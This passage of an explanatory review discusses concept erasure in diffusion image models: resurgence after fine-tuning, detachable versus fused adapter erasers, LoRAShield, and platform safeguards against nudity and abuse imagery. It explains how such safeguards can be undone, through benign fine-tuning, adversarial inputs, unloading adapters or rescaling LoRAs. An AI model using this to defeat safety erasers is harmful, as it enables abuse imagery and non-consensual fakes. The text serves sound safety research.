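| ESD | 14.4 → 95.0 | 19.2 → 99.0 | 54.7 → 84.0 |
| SDD | 55.6 → 96.5 | 0.0 → 35.5 | – |
| EraseDiff | 0.0 → 69.3 | 0.2 → 99.5 | 31.7 → 87.6 |
| SHS | 7.5 → 89.3 | 39.9 → 99.9 | 40.3 → 84.8 |
| SalUn | 36.3 → 93.9 | 83.1 → 91.3 | 84.0 → 87.2 |
| MACE | 4.2 → 39.1 | 4.5 → 3.3 | 27.5 → 31.9 |
| UCE | 0.1 → 0.4 | 2.3 → 3.0 | 64.9 → 67.0 |

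Suriyakumar and colleagues call this "concept resurgence". After ESD had erased celebrities, brief training on other people's faces brought nearly all of them back. The results for SalUn on objects and UCE on unsafe pictures are weaker evidence than they seem, because SalUn had barely erased the objects and UCE had left about two-thirds of the unsafe pictures. The effect was also smaller for Iron Man, tested as a copyrighted character, who reappeared in at most 37% of pictures.

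MACE, the only method here that fuses adapters, kept objects erased after fine-tuning, but not celebrities. In a version with ten celebrities erased, 20 steps of fine-tuning were enough to start bringing them back. For every method, fewer than 1% of the pictures showed an erased object when the prompt named something else, such as a car in place of an airplane.

#### How unrelated pictures can restore a concept

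A small example shows one way this can happen. Suppose a layer outputs a single number, where 1 means a recognisable face and 0 means none, and its weights are (1, 0.5). Celebrity A's text vector is (1, 0) and celebrity B's is (0.6, 0.8), so the layer outputs 1 for both.

A developer erases A by adding (−1, 0) to the weights. The new weights, (0, 0.5), give 0 for A but also reduce B to 0.4. If someone then fine-tunes the model on pictures of B, training adds a multiple of B's vector until B is back at 1. The required change is 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.36, 0.48), which makes the weights (0.36, 0.98). These give 0.36 for A, so more than a third of A's effect has returned even though the training set had no pictures of A. With enough other celebrities in the training set, their vectors could combine to form A's, and restoring the model's response to all of them would restore A completely.

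In this example, resurgence comes from repairing collateral change. An edit of (−1, 0.75) would also bring A to 0 but leave B at 1, so fine-tuning on B would have nothing to repair. This explanation fits the contrast between ESD, which badly damaged images of other celebrities in earlier tests, and MACE, which protects a list of them. It doesn't fit UCE, which also damaged images of other celebrities in those tests, because the celebrities it erased barely returned. Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest that UCE is more stable because it directly maps the target's text vector to the output for a broader concept. It may also be more stable because it makes larger edits, which 1,000 steps can't undo.

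They also offer a proof for a simplified, linear diffusion model. It states that the part of the fine-tuning gradient that falls in the erased concept's directions has a size of at least

2√(1 − α_t) · √γ

where 1 − α_t is larger at noisier steps and γ measures how much the fine-tuning's directions overlap with the concept's. They conclude that any overlap causes some resurgence. But γ is the overlap in whichever direction overlaps least. If the fine-tuning also affects a single direction that has nothing to do with the concept, γ is zero and the formula guarantees nothing. The experiments are much better evidence than the proof.

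### Reloading the eraser after fine-tuning

Keeping the eraser in a separate file could avoid this kind of resurgence. In the example, the user would fine-tune the original weights (1, 0.5) on pictures of B. These weights already give 1 for B, so training changes nothing. Loading the eraser afterwards brings A to 0, as intended. The eraser wasn't loaded during training, so training didn't push the weights to counteract it.

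The drawback is that the collateral change remains whenever the eraser is loaded. B is still at 0.4, whereas fine-tuning the fused model repaired it. Reloading also helps only if the eraser is off during fine-tuning. If it stays on, the training works against it just as it does against a fused edit.

Reloading an eraser on a fine-tuned model is the same as transferring it to that model, so the leftover D(c − s) applies again. It should be small when the fine-tuning pictures are mostly unrelated to the target, as in the resurgence experiments, but could be large when the fine-tune concentrates on the target. Suriyakumar and colleagues didn't test a removable eraser, so we can't tell from their results how much better reloading would do. The sample pictures from Chilloutmix and the other fine-tunes are encouraging, but they aren't compared with pictures made using a fused eraser.

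### An experiment to settle the question

The most useful test would take about ten checkpoints from one family, including photographic and anime fine-tunes, merges whose parents are known, and at least one fine-tune made for nudity. For a character, a style and nudity, researchers would generate 800 pictures on each checkpoint under four conditions:

- with no eraser, to measure how strongly that checkpoint draws the concept
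- with an eraser trained on the base model, at its usual strength
- with the same eraser at double strength
- with an eraser trained on that checkpoint by the same recipe

Researchers would count the pictures in which people or a purpose-built classifier still recognise the target, and compare pictures of unrelated subjects with those the same checkpoint makes without the eraser. The main result would be the difference in recognition rates between the transferred eraser and one trained on the checkpoint. With rates near 10%, 800 pictures per condition would be enough to detect a gap of about three percentage points. If transferred erasers fail because fine-tuning strengthens the target beyond what their correction can offset, the gap should be widest where fine-tuning strengthened the target most, and doubling the eraser's strength should narrow it.

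A second part would test for resurgence. In one run, researchers would fuse an eraser into the base model and fine-tune the result on harmless pictures. In another, they would fine-tune the original model on the same pictures and load the eraser afterwards. In a third, they would keep the eraser loaded but frozen during fine-tuning, to see whether the model's other weights change to counteract it.

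At the speeds Lyu and colleagues report, the first part would need roughly 90 hours of training and 80 hours of image generation on a single A100. The nudity erasers would take up most of the training time because they need five times as many steps as the others.

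## What erasure means when users choose which adapters load

An eraser that works on a new checkpoint still has no effect until someone loads it. The same 1.7 MB file can be a safeguard or just a personal preference, depending on who decides whether to load it, who sets its scale, and who can load other adapters alongside it.

### Who controls the eraser

| Situation | Who can unload the eraser or change its scale | Who can add other adapters | What the eraser protects against |
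|---|---|---|---|
| A user who wants the filter | The user | The user | Content the user didn't ask for |
| A hosted service with a fixed list of adapters | The operator | The operator | Users' prompts, as far as the erasure is thorough |
| A host that lets users add their own LoRAs | The operator | The user | Prompts, but not reliably LoRAs that bring the target back |
| A person running the files at home | That person | That person | Accidents, if the person keeps the eraser on |

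A teacher making illustrations for a lesson may not want nudity to turn up unasked. It doesn't matter that the teacher could switch the eraser off, because nobody is trying to defeat it. Civitai's *Calling All LLM Enthusiasts!* (2025), an appeal to the site's members for help with moderation, describes a similar arrangement in which users of its image generator can filter out sexual content by turning off a "mature" option, while the protections against sexual images of children always stay on. If the teacher lets the class type the prompts, the teacher has to lock the setting, because students who don't want the filter might switch it off.

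A hosted service with a fixed list can do that locking, because its users only send prompts and get pictures back. The operator has to lock the scale as well as the file, because a negative scale can strengthen the target. A single service may also give different users different rights. Replicate's *Safety checking* explains that the company, which runs image models for other people, keeps a safety checker on for pictures made through its website with SDXL, Flux and their fine-tunes, but lets developers who call the models from their own programs disable it. The checker is a filter, but if an eraser were offered on the same terms, developers could turn it off and website users could not.

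Hosts rarely rely on a single safeguard. In Thorn's third progress report, Portnoff lists Civitai's measures against abuse on its own servers: prompt checks, scans of generated images, user reports, and warnings. From April 2024 to January 2025, Civitai detected 252,511 prompts that broke its child safety rules, or 0.027% of all requests, which implies about 935 million requests. It confirmed 178 generated images as child sexual abuse material and reported them to the US clearing house for such cases. These figures can't be used to judge the erasers because they don't show how many more cases there would have been without them.

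The eraser's position is weaker when users can bring their own LoRAs. The layer then computes

y = Wx + α₁B₁A₁x + α₂B₂A₂x

where the operator controls the eraser (the first adapter) and the user controls the second, including its scale. The eraser's correction has a size that training fixed in advance. If the user's LoRA brings back some of the target, doubling α₂ brings back roughly twice as much, and the eraser can't adjust.

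No laboratory has measured how often this happens, but Civitai's experience gives some idea. In January 2025, the site told its members that its existing protections sometimes conflicted with LoRAs or reduced image quality, and were hard to adapt to newer model families such as Flux. The announcement doesn't name SPMs, but Civitai later said they were part of its moderation at the time. The site offered $1,000 for a replacement that would use a language model to rewrite prompts before they reached the image model. Such a system works with any checkpoint, but it can't stop a LoRA from adding something that isn't in the prompt.

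Someone running a model at home controls the whole setup, so the eraser works as it does for the teacher if they want it and offers no protection if they don't. According to a case study on Thorn's work published by the nonprofit coalition Partnership on AI (2024), models built on Stable Diffusion 1.5 were still the most popular means of producing sexual images of children in dark-web communities devoted to abuse. Some offenders had trained these models further with LoRAs. An optional eraser wouldn't hinder anyone in those communities. When Civitai announced its SPMs, it said that they could "disable an AI model's ability to generate harmful content". That may fairly describe the aim on Civitai's own servers, but it isn't true of a copy downloaded without the eraser.

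### The case for and against detachable erasure

Detachable erasure is most useful when the erasure turns out to be a mistake. If an adapter that erases Mickey Mouse also degrades images of Minnie, an operator can remove it and restore the original weights the same day. A developer who fused it into a public checkpoint can publish a corrected version but can't recall the copies people already have.

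Being able to remove an eraser also makes it easier to justify a strong one. Gandikota and colleagues trained ESD against nudity at three strengths, then had a classifier identify ten kinds of everyday object in the edited models' pictures:

| Strength η | Nudity erased, % | Loss of accuracy on everyday objects, % |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83 | 7 |
| 3 | 88 | 14 |
| 10 | 92 | 34 |

A developer who writes the edit into the weights has to choose one row for everybody. With adapters trained to strengths similar to those in the table, a children's service could accept the heavy losses in the last row, while a life-drawing course used the same checkpoint without an eraser. Operators could also match their erasers to local rules, as Lyu and colleagues intended for their library.

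Separate files are also easier to inspect. Anyone who has the checkpoint and the eraser can run the same prompt and random seed with and without the eraser to see what it changes. With a fused model, only someone who also has the original checkpoint can make this comparison.

The objection to a detachable eraser is that the base model still holds the concept. For anyone who doesn't want the eraser, publishing the two together is the same as publishing the model alone. This may not matter much if the target is a cartoon dog, but when it is abuse material or fake nudes of a real person, the harm falls on someone other than the user, and the users who most need stopping will leave the eraser off. Even on a hosted service, a new owner or a careless engineer can undo the erasure by changing one setting.

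Much of this disagreement depends on where the files are kept. If an operator keeps the model on its own servers, it gets the benefits of a detachable eraser and the objection mostly doesn't apply. If it publishes the weights, the objection is decisive for any user who wants the erased concept. Editing the weights would then be better, provided the edit really removes the concept.

### Avoiding a concept and no longer holding it

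That assumption can be tested. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) examines what remains in a model after its weights have been edited. The team is different from the one behind MACE, and two of its members, Rohit Gandikota and David Bau, had also worked on ESD.

The usual tests of erasure can be misread. If someone asks an edited model for a dog and gets an attractive picture with no dog in it, the erasure looks successful. But a diffusion model also produces an attractive picture in response to a meaningless string of letters, so the result might mean that the model can no longer draw dogs, or only that the word "dog" no longer leads to one.

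The weaker form of erasure is called guidance-based avoidance. In the notation used for ESD, naming a concept, such as "dog", changes the model's prediction from ε(∅) to ε(∅) + d. Avoidance alters d so that the name steers the picture somewhere else. The model may still be able to complete a picture of a dog if something other than the name starts it. The stronger form, destruction-based removal, makes pictures of dogs improbable whatever the prompt. A model edited this way tends to produce the closest thing it can still draw.

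To tell the two apart, Lu and colleagues erased ten objects and three artistic styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with seven methods. One of them, gradient ascent, trains the model to get worse at the concept. Task Vector fine-tunes a model on the concept and then subtracts the change from the original weights. STEREO trains against prompts that bring the concept back. RECE calculates new weights from a formula, as UCE does, but repeats the calculation to remove text vectors that could still produce the concept. Every figure is the percentage of pictures in which a classifier found the concept.

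| Method | Ordinary prompts (lower is better) | Inputs chosen to bring the concept back (lower is better) | Pictures begun by the original model (lower is better) | Unrelated concepts (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 42.7 | 75.0 |
| ESD, cross-attention only | 3.6 | 65.9 | 37.8 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 36.5 | 71.7 |
| ESD, other layers | 1.0 | 31.8 | 32.5 | 70.4 |
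| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.2 | 52.8 |
| Task Vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 2.4 | 60.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 52.2 |

All seven methods appear to succeed on ordinary prompts. The next two columns show that UCE, RECE and both versions of ESD mostly make the model avoid the concept, while the other three come much closer to removing it. The methods that leave the least of the concept behind also do the most damage to everything else, as the last column shows.

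The original model completes the first five of 50 steps, which may already include a rough outline of the picture. That outline alone isn't enough for the classifier to find the concept, because gradient ascent scored only 1.1% from the same starting points. Another test, in which the models filled in a missing part of a picture, is less informative because the classifier judged the whole picture, including the part that was already there. It found the concept in 62% to 69% of cases for every method.

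The division isn't sharp. STEREO's figure rose from 3.2% to 21.2% when the original model completed ten steps instead of five, so STEREO seems to have kept more of the concept than the first tests suggested.

#### Where adapters belong

None of the seven methods is an adapter, so placing adapters in this scheme requires some inference. With the eraser unloaded, nothing is missing from the model. With it loaded, most of the erasers described earlier probably count as avoidance. LECO, SPMs and UnHype all train on variants of the ESD objective, which mainly changes what the model generates from the target's name. Their protective features bring them even closer to avoidance. In Stable Diffusion, for instance, UnHype uses the original model for the empty-prompt prediction, so everything that prediction contains about the target stays available.

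GLoCE is harder to classify. It responds to features of the image as it forms, so it could also catch a target that the prompt doesn't name. That would make it more than a change of guidance, but it blocks the concept without removing it. MACE trains the model to stop attending to the target's name, which seems like avoidance. Lu and colleagues mention MACE among the methods with mixed behaviour, but their main results include no figures for it.

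Whether an eraser can be detached is separate from whether it destroys the concept. A developer could train an adapter's two thin matrices by gradient ascent. The model might then behave as if it had never learned the concept while the adapter is loaded, but unloading it would bring the concept back in full. ESD permanently changes the weights so that the model avoids the concept, without removing what the model has learned about it.

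### Testing the permanence claim

In their 2023 paper, Gandikota and colleagues called ESD permanent and concluded that it "eliminates the need for post-inference filters". Teams including Li and colleagues have since made erased concepts reappear in models with edited weights, so it is possible to get around such an edit.

Editing the weights can still make a difference because it is harder to undo. Disabling an adapter takes one command and no skill, and it restores the original model exactly. Recovering a concept from edited weights takes technical knowledge and computing time, and the result may be worse. In tests by Lu and colleagues, the classifier recognised the target in 78% of the unedited model's pictures. Inputs chosen to recover the target brought that figure back to 66% for the version of ESD that edits cross-attention, but only to 32% for the version that edits other layers.

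That extra effort matters much less when the original checkpoint is public, as it is for every Stable Diffusion model in these experiments. Someone who wants the erased concept can download the unedited version. Effort also does little to stop a community that shares files, because one skilled person can do the work and everyone else can download the result. The tests of concept resurgence also showed that a user may bring a concept back by accident while fine-tuning on harmless pictures.

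Fusing an eraser mainly protects against casual users and forgetfulness, since most people run a model as it comes and a fused eraser leaves no separate file to load. The benefit is greatest when the developer never publishes the unedited weights. Black Forest Labs (2026), the maker of FLUX, takes roughly this approach with safety training, though it doesn't call the training an eraser. It reports that targeted training after the main run reduced vulnerabilities in its models by 77% to 98% before release. It still relies on moderation by whoever deploys the model to handle most of what remains.

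A developer could also try to keep the concept out by filtering the training data, but this takes far more computation than ESD, which needs only 1,000 training steps. According to Gandikota and colleagues, the filtered training of Stable Diffusion 2.0 took 150,000 GPU-hours, and the model still produced about half as many pictures with exposed body parts as version 1.4.

### Building the restriction into the LoRA

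A host that accepts users' LoRAs can also edit the LoRAs themselves. *LoRAShield* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) considers people who share a LoRA trained on their own face or artwork and don't want strangers to make nude or violent pictures with it. Before publishing the LoRA, the platform edits it so that it still draws the face but no longer works with the forbidden concept. A user who unloads the LoRA to escape the restriction can no longer generate the face either.

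Let t be the text vector of the forbidden concept and s that of a safe alternative. The original LoRA changes a layer's weights by ΔW, and the edited one changes them by ΔŴ. At an adapter scale of 1, the edit aims for

(W + ΔŴ)t = (W + ΔW)s

so that the forbidden prompt has the effect that the safe one had before. A penalty on ‖ΔŴ − ΔW‖² keeps the rest of the LoRA close to the original.

A language model generates five synonyms and five opposites for the forbidden concept so that the edit covers other wordings. Training also adds small changes to the weights, chosen to make the edit fail, so that the edit has to work despite them. Finally, the program compresses the result back to the LoRA's original rank. The edit takes about 14 seconds and 0.23 GB of memory, and the platform doesn't need the owner's private pictures.

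#### An eraser tied to something the user wants

The base model can already draw nudity, so the edited LoRA has to cancel the base model's response to t as well as its own. In effect, it contains an eraser, and that eraser is the right size for only one scale. If the user loads the file at scale β instead, the formula above gives

(W + βΔŴ)t = (1 − β)Wt + β(W + ΔW)s

Setting β to 0.5 restores half of the base model's response to the forbidden concept, but it also halves the LoRA's contribution to the face. Because of this link, Chen and colleagues argue that people who want convincing fakes will keep the scale high. They tried scales from 0.2 to 1, and nudity stayed low at 0.4 and above. This is better than the formula suggests, though the formula describes only one layer.

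Their main nudity test used LoRAs for two artistic styles on Stable Diffusion 1.5, DreamShaper and Realistic Vision. The edit reduced nudity scores from 0.28–0.74 to 0.02–0.13. The researchers looked at the pictures and found that many of the remaining detections were false alarms. Pictures from harmless prompts matched their prompts about as well as before.

The evidence that those pictures stayed the same is weaker. The edit changed them by an LPIPS of 0.29 to 0.41, compared with 0.54 to 0.67 for a new random seed. Chen and colleagues conclude that the side effects are acceptable, but a new seed usually gives a completely different picture, so an edit could change a portrait less than a new seed does and still alter it noticeably.

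They also loaded the edited LoRA together with five popular LoRAs from Civitai, a situation that any host accepting user-supplied adapters has to handle. The nudity score never rose above 0.08, but only one combination was a demanding test. With a LoRA that adjusts clothing, the unedited file scored 0.70 and the edited one 0.08. With the other four, even the unedited file scored only 0.06 to 0.22, so there was little nudity to prevent.

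In that test, the two measures for handling other wordings seem to have added little to the basic edit. The nudity score was 0.02 without either measure and 0.00 with both.

#### What LoRAShield leaves open

Chen and colleagues exclude the use of an edited LoRA on a different base model, because a mismatch lowers the quality of the pictures. Yet people routinely load one LoRA on several fine-tunes of the same model. If fine-tuning has changed the layer by D, the forbidden prompt now produces

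(W + D + ΔŴ)t = (W + ΔW)s + Dt

The extra term Dt could be large on a checkpoint fine-tuned for nudity. Chen and colleagues tested three base models but report a separate editing time for each, which suggests that they edited each LoRA for the model they tested it on.

The method can't stop everyone, since a determined person could train a new LoRA on pictures made with the edited one. It is meant to make casual misuse too much trouble. It also works only if nobody has the unedited file, so it comes too late for LoRAs that people have already shared.

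LoRAShield's protection is also narrow. It tries to stop people from combining a particular face or style with the forbidden concept, which is what harms the person who shared the file. Anyone who only wants nudity can still use the base model without the LoRA. Preventing the combination is more achievable than keeping nudity out of a model that many people already have.

### What platforms and hosts say they do

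Civitai is the clearest example of a platform using erasers. According to its code page, Civitai uses them against both sexual images of children and what it calls "Toxic Mature Content". The other companies describe different measures. Stability AI's *Annual Integrity Transparency Report*, which covers April 2024 to April 2025, lists removing harmful material from the training data, preventing harmful use, and enforcing its usage policy. Invoke, which offers image generation as both a hosted service and free software, told Thorn that it monitors prompts on the hosted service.

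A platform's claims about erasers also don't guarantee that its safeguards work. Despite Civitai's stated protections, Chen and colleagues used LoRAs of political figures on the site's own generator to make pictures they consider misuse, and they show two examples. They don't say which safeguards were running, so the examples don't show that SPMs in particular failed.

Civitai and Invoke made their promises to Thorn voluntarily. If the law imposed a duty, an eraser's value in meeting it would depend on how the law defined that duty. If a rule covered the pictures a service produces, an eraser that the operator locks in place could help the service comply. If the rule instead covered what a published model is able to produce, a detachable eraser should count for very little, because the same files can produce the target as soon as someone leaves the eraser off. A fused eraser would count for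 more, but the tests by Lu and colleagues show that people could still argue about what the model is "able" to do.

### Erasers that hide things

The training objective works the same way whether or not the target is harmful. Lyu and colleagues warn that someone could use their method to conceal or rewrite particular events. One of their own erasers turns Luke Skywalker into Darth Vader. In principle, someone could train an eraser the same way with the name of a massacre as the target and a street festival as the surrogate. Lu and colleagues raise a similar concern about suppressing culturally or politically important subjects.

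A viewer would have trouble noticing that a concept had been erased, because an edited model still draws something plausible, much as it would for a subject it had never learned. Imprecise erasers are easier to detect because they also spoil images of related subjects. SPMs cause little of this collateral change, which makes them attractive to an image service but would also make them good at concealing an erasure.

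A suspicious user who has the adapter files could check what an eraser removes by comparing pictures made with and without it, although this requires guessing the right prompt. For an SPM, there may be a quicker way. In the layers that process text, its detecting vector responds directly to text vectors, so a program could run through the text encoder's whole vocabulary and list the words that produce the strongest responses.

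Users of a hosted service can't do any of this. An eraser constrains these users the most, and they can find out the least about it. They could compare the service's pictures with those from a public copy of the same checkpoint, if one exists.

#### Who should choose the targets

Lyu and colleagues call for stronger oversight and review, and want users to understand how a model is governed. They don't say who should do the reviewing. In practice, whoever runs the service or shares the file decides.

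Civitai's two settings suggest a reasonable way to divide decisions between the platform and the user. Its protection against sexual images of children is always on, because the harm falls on people who have no say in what the user does. Its filter for ordinary sexual content is optional, because that largely depends on what the user wants to see. But even an uncontroversial purpose can lead to a very broad target. When Civitai announced its SPMs, it said they could remove "the concept of children" from existing models. Without a gate, an eraser for that target would also affect requests for family portraits.

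LoRAShield lets a LoRA's owner decide which pictures it may produce, which makes sense when people share LoRAs of their own faces. On sites such as Civitai, though, the person who trained a LoRA is often not the person it depicts. In one test, Chen and colleagues used pictures of Donald Trump made with a LoRA from Civitai. Under their scheme, the member who shared that LoRA would decide which pictures of Trump it may produce. If the person depicted decided instead, a politician could block satire.

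Neither rule settles cases like these, but operators could at least publish each eraser's target and surrogate, the date they started using it, and who asked for it. For most targets, this information wouldn't help a would-be abuser. A historian could use it to find out that a service had erased an event, and could then object.
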